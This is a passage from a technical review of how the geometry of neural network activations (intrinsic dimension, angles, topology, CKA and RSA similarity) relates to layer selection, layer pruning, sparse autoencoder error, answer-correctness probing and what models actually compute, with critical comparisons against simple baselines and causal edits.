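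The simplest alternative to measuring the dimension is to choose a layer at a fixed depth. In ESM-2, the dimension stays low across so many layers that almost any middle layer would have worked. In three image transformers, the activations matched the image classes best at about 40% of the depth, regardless of model size, so choosing the layer at that depth would have worked as well as measuring the dimension.

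Language models have less regular profiles. Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, although sentiment was still clearest at the first minimum. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of every language model tested, and a second peak near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Mabrok found that the dimension peaked at about 19 to 22 in six models, only 1% to 3% of the number of units per layer.

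*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) found that the number of principal components needed to reconstruct activations inside each MLP also peaks in the middle layers of 58 language models. This number differs from intrinsic dimension. For example, a ring of points has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs two components. The peak appeared with both English and Chinese text and mostly remained after fine-tuning.

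### Does the geometry beat a random choice?

The advantage of intermediate layers over the last layer is well established. *Layer by Layer* reports that they often do better across 32 text-embedding tasks. *Where to Read a Frozen Audio Encoder* compares seven audio models and reports that the last layer could score 24 to 38 points lower than an earlier one. It is harder to show that geometry is a good way to find these better layers.

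Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select several layers at once with a method called LOES, which does use labels:

1. For each layer, fit a linear regression from the activations to the labels. Pick the layer with the best combination of low error and variance spread evenly over its directions.
2. For every other layer, remove the part that the chosen layers already predict, and measure how much of the remaining error the rest can explain.
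3. Add the layer with the best score. The score also rewards evenly spread variance and well-separated class averages, and penalises similarity to layers already chosen.
4. Stop at three or four layers and train a classifier on all of them together.

The table gives the average accuracy on seven text-classification tasks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the printed averages don't match them.

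| Layers given to the classifier | ModernBERT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Last four | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Four chosen by curvature | 55.7 | 72.1 |
| Four chosen by entropy | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Four chosen by intrinsic dimension | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Four chosen by LOES | 64.9 | 73.3 |

Batra and colleagues also tried random layers of ModernBERT on two of the tasks. Four random layers scored 77.5% and 93.9%, about a point below LOES (78.5% and 94.5%) and well above the four layers chosen by intrinsic dimension (73.7% and 90.4%). Random choices vary, and three random layers scored only 66.8% and 88.6%. But the four-layer result suggests that much of the gain comes from giving the classifier several different layers, and that choosing them by intrinsic dimension can be worse than choosing them at random.

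The main practical advantage of LOES is its speed. It selected layers in five seconds, while training a probe on every layer and taking the best four matched its performance but took 14 minutes.

The best layers also depend on the task. In the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0, LOES chose layers 0 to 3 for detecting fake speech and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotion. A rule that ignores labels always picks the same layers for a given set of recordings, so it can't be right for both tasks. LOES can adapt to the task because it is largely a probing method, so it also has the limits of a probe.

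### Pruning layers that barely turn the activations

Deleting layers makes a model smaller and faster. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues proposed a geometric way to choose them in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024). For every run of n consecutive layers, they measure the angle between the activation that enters the run and the one that leaves it:

cos θ = h(ℓ) · h(ℓ+n) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(ℓ+n)‖).

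They delete the run of layers with the smallest average angle and can then briefly retrain the model, a step called healing. They reason that if a run barely turns the residual stream, the layers above it will receive almost the same input without it.

As deeper layers were pruned from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, its accuracy at first held on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It fell immediately on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues inferred that reasoning needs the deeper layers more than recalling facts does.

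However, a layer that turns its input by only a small angle can still be essential. The layer from earlier sections that adds a tenth of the product of the square's coordinates turns each corner by only 4 degrees, while a layer that deletes the second coordinate turns each corner by 45 degrees. If the network's final step uses only that product, the network fails without the 4-degree layer.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved a general version of this. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any angle score above zero, however small, they can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly, but removing the layer with the lowest score makes every answer wrong. That layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes in directions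 that don't affect the answer.

A constructed network shows only what is possible, so they also removed layers one at a time from three real models. Layer 16 of OLMo had a small angle, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would be a perfect relationship.

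A layer's importance also varied by task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered performance by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a coding dataset, but ranking the layers by angle gave similar results on every dataset.

An alternative is to measure the accuracy with each layer deleted in turn, remove the layer whose deletion does the least harm, and repeat. Removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B this way left an average accuracy of 65.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the angle method and 70.0% for the full model. But it took hours instead of minutes, and the result depended heavily on the data used to measure accuracy. With general web text, the average fell to 50.2%.

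Healing removes most of these differences. After Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers and retrained the model, even choosing layers at random was competitive. When they deleted half, the angle method clearly beat random deletion. The angle method kept 31.2% of the possible score above chance, random deletion kept 20.5%, and the direct method kept 42.2%. So the angle carries some information about which layers matter, but retraining makes it nearly unnecessary at the moderate levels of pruning that people are most likely to use.

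### What a pruned model can still do

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models with two to eight billion parameters, then retrained the pruned models on answers written by the originals. After pruning by angle and retraining, Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution or a program.

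Training specifically on GSM8K did not close the gap.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Original | Pruned | Retrained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

The pruned models had lost some basic arithmetic, so the greater chance of error in long solutions doesn't fully explain the difference. Shrestha and colleagues tested the models on problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered only to 51.1%. One pruned model worked through a word problem sensibly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

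Pruned models also made more errors in closing parentheses and defining variables in code. Summarisation held up much better when they removed single layers.

Even extensive retraining may not fully restore a pruned model. A public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B still had large deficits in simple arithmetic after training on about 94 billion more tokens. Its makers chose the layers and training data differently, so this is only supporting evidence.

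*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that nearly all layers matter for the token the model is currently predicting, but that computations in the second half of the network depend little on one another. Removing one of these layers therefore loses its own contribution without disrupting the rest. This account is more careful than the conclusion that many late layers do very little, which *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* could suggest. A pruned model is best tested on the task it will perform, since neither a small angle nor a good multiple-choice score shows that it can still do arithmetic.

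### Pruning layers where the neighbours stay together

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, use topology, the study of features such as connected pieces and holes, to find layers where the arrangement of prompts is stable:

1. Take the last token's activation for each of several hundred prompts, and link every point to its four nearest neighbours at that layer.
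2. Fill in each triangle whose three corners are all linked, and likewise for larger groups. Then list the loops that remain unfilled.
3. Between neighbouring layers, keep only the links and filled shapes that exist in both. This shows which loops survive from one layer to the next, a technique called zigzag persistence.
4. For each layer, compute the share of its loops that also exist in other layers, giving nearby layers more weight. Delete the layers where this share is within 10% of its maximum.

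Loops formed and vanished quickly in the early layers, while those formed in the middle layers tended to persist. The final two or three layers rearranged the points again. The table compares this criterion with the angle method when both remove the same number of layers.

| Model and test | Full model | Topology | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 65.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
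| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoGrande | 77.4 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B, WinoGrande | 63.3 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

Each WinoGrande question requires choosing which of two nouns a sentence refers to, so guessing scores 50%. The topology and angle methods chose the same layers in Llama 3, but topology did much better in Mistral and the angle did better in Pythia. Neither method preserved the model's full ability.

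The large difference in Mistral may depend on very few layers. When Gardinazzi and colleagues deleted five-layer blocks at different depths, most deletions in the second half did little harm to performance on WinoGrande. But removing the two or three layers just before the final rearrangement sharply lowered MMLU scores in both Mistral and Llama 3. A fixed rule that deletes layers from the second half but keeps the last several might therefore do as well as either method, and would be the fairest baseline.

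*Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (2026), by the same team, extended the work to Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and a 20-billion-parameter model. Pruning in the stable region maintained MMLU performance. The 20-billion-parameter model showed a similar trend but was more sensitive to pruning. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and Shrestha and colleagues' findings suggest that pruned models are most likely to pass this kind of test. The loops describe how prompts are arranged relative to one another, and a layer could do essential arithmetic on each prompt without changing which prompts are neighbours.

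### Predicting where sparse autoencoders will struggle

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations into directions that they can try to interpret. A larger dictionary of directions reduces the error, but by different amounts at different layers. Zaher and colleagues tested whether the shape of the layer cloud predicts this, using 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they fitted

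error ≈ A n^(−α),

where n is the number of directions in the dictionary. If α is 0.15, a dictionary four times as large reduces the error by 19%. If α is 0.05, the reduction is only 7%.

Across the layers of the 9B model, one measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation in α, and intrinsic dimension explained 81%. Both change with depth, so the simplest alternative explanation is depth itself. To test it, Zaher and colleagues left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and then predicted α for them. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any smooth function of depth they tried.

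Intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to vary together in real layers, so the researchers also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial clouds in which each varied separately. Among clouds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

This is one of the better predictive results in the field, because the geometry came from different texts than the errors and predicted them better than a sensible baseline did. But some of this success follows from how the measures are constructed. The main curvature measure is how badly a flat plane fits each neighbourhood of the cloud, and a sparse autoencoder has to build its approximation from flat pieces, so a poor fit by the plane predicts a poor fit by the autoencoder.

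The regressions were also fitted separately to each model, so planning for a new model would first require training some autoencoders on it. An analyst could instead train two small dictionaries at each layer and extrapolate from their errors.

Zaher and colleagues invoke the Fisher metric but do not compute it, and they measure errors as ordinary squared distances. Their study can therefore help predict how much of an activation an autoencoder will miss, but not whether the missing part affects the model's predictions.

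### Judging answers from displacements

A probe trained to recognise correct answers on one dataset often fails on another, perhaps because it has learned which words tend to appear in correct answers. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, try to avoid this by classifying the displacements between layers instead of the activations:

1. Give the model a question followed by one candidate answer.
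2. Record every token's displacement at every layer.
3. Put the displacements in order, first by token and then by layer.
4. Feed the sequence to an LSTM, a small network that reads its input step by step, and train it to predict whether the answer is correct.

They first tried simple properties of the path, such as speed and curvature. Speed was the most useful, but none was reliable across datasets, which is further reason to doubt that a single number such as curvature tracks good reasoning.

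Using Llama 3.1 8B, Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM on one of eight question-answering datasets at a time and tested it on the other seven and a ninth. Whichever dataset it was trained on, its average accuracy on the others was 0.8 to 11.7 points higher than a linear probe's.

They also say the classifier consistently beats the language model's own answers, even when the prompt includes worked examples. Their averages support this for only three of the eight training sets. Each method has an advantage the other lacks, because the classifier has trained on labelled answers and the language model can compare all the options.

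The linear probe is a weak baseline because it reads one token at one middle layer. The paper's other experiments show more clearly where the gain comes from. The table gives the average accuracy on new datasets for three training sets of science questions.

| Input to the classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
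| All tokens, one layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Last token, all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| All displacements, order discarded | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All activations, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

Reading many layers clearly helps. Using displacements instead of activations helped a lot on OpenBookQA, hurt on ARC-Challenge and made almost no difference on ARC-Easy, for an average gain of less than a point. The small average gain is not very surprising, because displacements lose little information. A token's displacements add up to its last activation minus its first, so the LSTM can recover much of what it would have learned from the activations.

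Order seems to matter too, but the version without order also omits which layer and token each displacement came from. Its lower accuracy could mean that the shape of the path is informative, or just that a classifier needs inputs identified by layer. A linear probe on the last token's activations from all layers at once would be a useful baseline, but it is missing.

Damirchi and colleagues ran a similar test on toxic language, training on one dataset and testing on another in which the toxicity is mostly implicit. The LSTM did better than the linear probe in all four models. Displacements did better than activations in three of them, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse by 1.2 points in the fourth.

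The preprint describes the method as finding "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning. The abstract of the version published at the ACL conference replaces this phrase with "structural patterns", a more modest wording that fits the evidence better. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM's features are hard to interpret, and nobody has edited a displacement to see whether the model's answer changes.

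The question-answering tests also used answers supplied by the datasets. Damirchi and colleagues leave errors in a model's own written reasoning to future work, and those are the errors a monitor would most need to catch.

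## When geometry and computation come apart

Researchers who use geometry to explain a network usually rely on an argument that few papers spell out:

1. A geometric measure changes between two layers.
2. The change comes from what the layers compute, rather than from scale, the architecture or a few unusual inputs.
3. The model's output depends on what changed.

Therefore, the measure describes the computation.

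Sampling error alone can make two layers' point clouds look far apart, so a large estimated distance may not reflect a real difference between the underlying measures. A layer can also compute something new without changing the measure. For example, if a layer swaps corners A and B of the rotating square, the Wasserstein distance between the measures before and after the swap is zero.

The second premise fails when a few images with plain backgrounds produce the bright blocks in a CKA heat map. It may also fail for U-shaped transport profiles, which a single activation vector with a very large norm can produce. Simple controls catch many such cases. But a measure can pass them all and still be a poor guide to what a network computes, because representations with many geometries can implement the same function.

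### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that networks with the same function can have very different hidden geometry, and that networks with the same hidden geometry can have different functions. Their networks have two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

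(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Inserting Q and its inverse changes the hidden layer from h to Qh but leaves the output the same for every possible input.

Suppose the inputs are the four corners of the square, W₁ leaves them unchanged, and W₂ = (1, 0), so the network outputs the first coordinate. If Q divides the first coordinate by 10, the readout W₂Q⁻¹ becomes (10, 0). Corner A moves to (0.1, 1), close to B at (−0.1, 1), although the network gives A and B opposite answers. If Q instead divides the second coordinate by 10, A is close to D, which has the same answer. The two networks give the same output on every input, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.02.

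To get different functions from the same geometry, we can keep the original hidden layer and change the readout from (1, 0) to (0, 1). CKA between the hidden layers is then exactly 1, but the outputs for B and D change sign.

Canonical correlation would be unaffected by Q, but it would not solve the whole problem, because a hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task never needs, as long as the readout discards them or cancels them out. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom a network can have, using a digit classifier with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

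*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. One way to change the geometry without changing the output is to add a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero. If its incoming weights are large, the unit can dominate the table of similarities between inputs.

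Wider networks have more of this freedom. A wide enough ReLU network can represent 1,000 typical photographs so that the similarities between them correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen table of similarities, while still computing the same function. The proof guarantees this full range of correlations only with about half a million spare units, far more than a layer of an ordinary model has, but even one spare unit can greatly distort the similarities.

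Different geometries also arise without anyone constructing them. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting weights and found six different solutions. The solutions formed two families, and the similarity tables of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other.

### Robustness to errors in the weights

Separately trained networks often develop similar geometry, so something must limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues showed that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise limits it. Both depend only on the function from input to output, which inserting Q doesn't change.

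Noise in the weights has a different effect because it acts on each layer separately. If every weight in the example has a small random error of the same variance, the expected squared error in the output is roughly proportional to

‖W₁x‖² + ‖x‖² ‖W₂‖².

The network therefore does best when both its hidden activations and its readout weights are small. The table applies this formula to four versions of the network that outputs the square's first coordinate.

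| Hidden layer for input (x, y) | Readout | CKA with the correct answers | Relative error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| (x/10, y) | (10, 0) | 0.01 | 201.0 |
| (x, y/10) | (1, 0) | 0.99995 | 3.0 |
| (1.19x, 0) | (0.84, 0) | 1 | 2.8 |

Shrinking the useful coordinate requires a large readout weight, which amplifies errors. The last network, the most robust one possible, drops the useless coordinate, so its hidden geometry matches that of the answers. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to weight noise always selects a unique table of similarities, which depends only on the training data.

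The proof assumes a linear network that already fits its training data as well as possible, with independent random errors in its weights. Experiments on nonlinear digit classifiers supported its conclusion. Adding useless units, duplicating units or rescaling them made the classifiers more sensitive to weight noise.

Theiss and colleagues also found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights gives a nonlinear network a unique geometry. Weight decay pushes training toward smaller weights, but it competes with the rest of the training objective. We therefore have reason to expect that geometry reflects the task in some trained networks, but no guarantee that it does in a particular language model.

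### Simple features take up more of the variance

Geometry can be misleading even about features that a network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had an easy output, the value of one input, and a hard output, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The other 27 inputs were noise. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, even on new inputs.

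In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before a network's outputs, while a hard feature explained only about 5%, even though both were equally important to the network's behaviour. Because CKA multiplies variances, a match between two such layers on the easy feature would add roughly 100 times as much to their similarity score as a match on the hard one.

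In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. One network still did the easy task perfectly when the researchers kept only those two components, but its accuracy on the hard task stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

RSA was also misleading. It showed networks trained on both tasks as very similar to networks trained on only the easy task and very different from networks trained on only the hard task. It showed little similarity even among networks trained on only the hard task.

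Editing the activations confirmed that the small share of variance mattered. Moving them along either feature's direction could flip every answer on that feature's task without changing any on the other, and the hard feature required a smaller shift.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training the hard task first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because the network can compute the hard feature in many ways, which spreads the feature's signal over more directions. Training the hard task first and counting the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the gap. The geometry therefore depends on how the network learned as well as on what it computes.

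The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In one experiment, shape accounted for more variance than colour in image classifiers with residual connections, although colour was easier to learn. This makes variance even harder to interpret, because an analyst can't correct for the bias by assuming it always favours easy features.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that networks have less freedom when their task is hard. They consider two networks that solve the same task and whose final layers match up to a linear map and a shift. If both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, the individual units in each earlier layer of one network correspond to those of the other, apart from order and scale.

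The proof relies on the nonlinearity. A ReLU unit bends the function at the point where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove the bend. If two networks match after the ReLU and the next layer uses every unit, their units must bend the function in the same places. The two-layer example with Q has no such bends, so its hidden units can be mixed freely.

The theorem also excludes some exceptional settings of the weights. Randomly drawn weights would almost never have these settings, but trained weights aren't drawn at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptions. When the final layers match only approximately, the error can grow with each step back through the layers. If it doubled at every layer, it would be 1,024 times larger after ten layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the growth rates for standard architectures.

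The main disagreement is about minimality. Theiss and colleagues point out that developers usually build larger models for harder tasks, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have many more weights than it needs while still using most of the units in each layer. They also argue that language models would not keep improving with size if the extra capacity went unused. That is suggestive, but nobody has measured what share of the units a task requires. One could estimate this share by narrowing individual layers, retraining, and seeing when performance drops.

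Even if trained models turn out to be nearly minimal, CKA and RSA scores could still be misleading. Two networks can have matching units but different scales or numbers of copies, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that raw similarity scores can then differ a lot. In transformers, their theory matches individual MLP units and attention heads but aligns the residual stream only up to a linear map and a shift. An analyst who compares the residual streams of two models with CKA therefore still faces the problem of Q.

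### When similar layers do guarantee similar abilities

Almudévar and Ortega show that representational similarity implies functional similarity under a stricter definition, which counts two layers as similar only if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. An ideal decoder could then solve any task equally well from either layer, provided that the input determines the answer. They prove a similar result for limited decoders. For instance, if linear maps can convert each layer into the other without loss, linear decoders can do the same tasks with either layer.

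This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding of identical hidden layers in networks with different functions, because the two papers use "function" in different senses. Almudévar and Ortega ask what a new readout could do with a layer, while Braun and colleagues ask what the existing readout does. In the square example, the networks with readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden layers that support exactly the same tasks, although the networks disagree about two of the four corners.

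Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they measured how much of each layer's variance a fitted map could reconstruct from the other layer, and took the lower value. They also applied a fitted conversion to one network's activations and fed the result into the later layers of the other network. As the reconstructed share approached 100%, the probability that the combined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with poor reconstruction also worked well when combined, so similar abilities don't require similar activations.

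Only perfect reconstruction guarantees that the layers support the same tasks. In the earlier example with coordinates (10a, b), deleting b leaves 99% of the variance reconstructible, but no reader can recover b. The experiments may not have exposed this problem, because they tested labels the networks had learned to predict, or coarser versions of them. A label that accounts for little of the variance would be a harder test.

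The proofs also assume deterministic networks and a class of maps that is closed under composition. The experiments covered only image classifiers without attention and compared only networks of the same broad type, so we can't tell from them how close real transformer layers come to meeting the definition.

### Editing the property that was measured

None of these results can replace a direct test of whether a model's output depends on a particular geometric property. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) notes that finding structured information in an activation does not show that the model uses it. The best test changes the measured property and as little else as possible. Deleting the whole layer is too crude because it also removes everything else the layer does.

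Haim and McNamee studied how three models answer calendar questions. They first used ordinary steering vectors, computed as differences between average activations. Steering the starting month or the number of months, at that word's own position in the prompt, shifted the answer mainly when applied in the first two thirds of the layers. Steering the final token towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third. The switch was sharp in all three models, and they interpret it as a change from processing the context to forming a prediction.

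This is also roughly the depth at which angles between activations begin to track differences in the predictions. That link disappeared when Haim and McNamee shuffled the words of the texts. Their separate edits to angle and length support the third premise, because only rotating the final activation shifted the model's preference between months, and only in the late layers.

The late-layer result is partly true by construction, because the direction of the final activation determines the ranking of the tokens. The more informative finding is that direction already gave this control with about a third of the layers left before the output.

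The early-layer results are harder to interpret. Rotating the activation of a number word failed at every depth, even though adding a steering vector to it worked in early layers. But the number comes before the month in these prompts, so its activation is the same in every prompt that uses that number. Adding the steering vector therefore produces exactly the new number's activation, and rotating the original activation produces a vector with the same direction but the original length. The next layer normalises its input, so the two edits should have similar effects unless the lengths differ greatly. The comparison needs repeating before anyone concludes that direction alone has no effect in early layers.

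*Fisher-IRG* (2026) tests geometry by exchanging parts of activations between inputs. In all 21 combinations of language model and meaning group, changes in meaning affected the output mainly through a subspace chosen with the Fisher metric. The Fisher metric already measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction, so this result is less surprising than a successful edit based on CKA or curvature would be.

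A successful edit doesn't rule out other influences on the same answer. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often use methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to edit. A strong edit can also overwhelm weaker features that normally contribute. Edits can show that one feature matters, but an analyst needs to test many behaviours to find out what it leaves unexplained.

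### A circle of months and an addition circuit

Tracing a circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular task, can reveal what a geometric description leaves out. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, which could suggest that it finds the answer by moving halfway round instead.

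The researchers established this by searching for small subspaces of the residual stream that they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as predicted in over 95% of cases. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests the model had already combined the month with the number.

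They also moved results between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a calendar question tended to make the model answer February. Moving a calendar result into a sum made the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made it output a month.

The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. Different groups of these neurons track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although only some of these tasks have answers that naturally form a circle.

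At the final token, the circle of answers did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. All three premises can be true of this late circle: it appears as activations pass through the layers, it is plausibly a product of training, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed the same model's answers by moving activations around such a loop at layer 28. Together, these premises don't establish that the model calculates the answer by moving around the circle. The edits show that later layers can read an answer from the loop, but the model could already have computed that answer by ordinary addition ten layers earlier.

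The circuit also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the model had often calculated the right sum (here, 30) but failed to convert it to the right month. Moving the internal result into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum in 63% of these tests. A distance between the activations before and after layer 18 could show that they changed, but not that the change was addition or that the mistake happened in a later step.

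This extra detail takes more work to obtain and is available for fewer inputs. These experiments required tasks with known intermediate results, whereas an analyst can compute a distance between layers on any text. The circuit is also unlikely to be the whole mechanism. The researchers had to amplify the signals from the repeating cycles to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that the cycles do not fully control the later layers.
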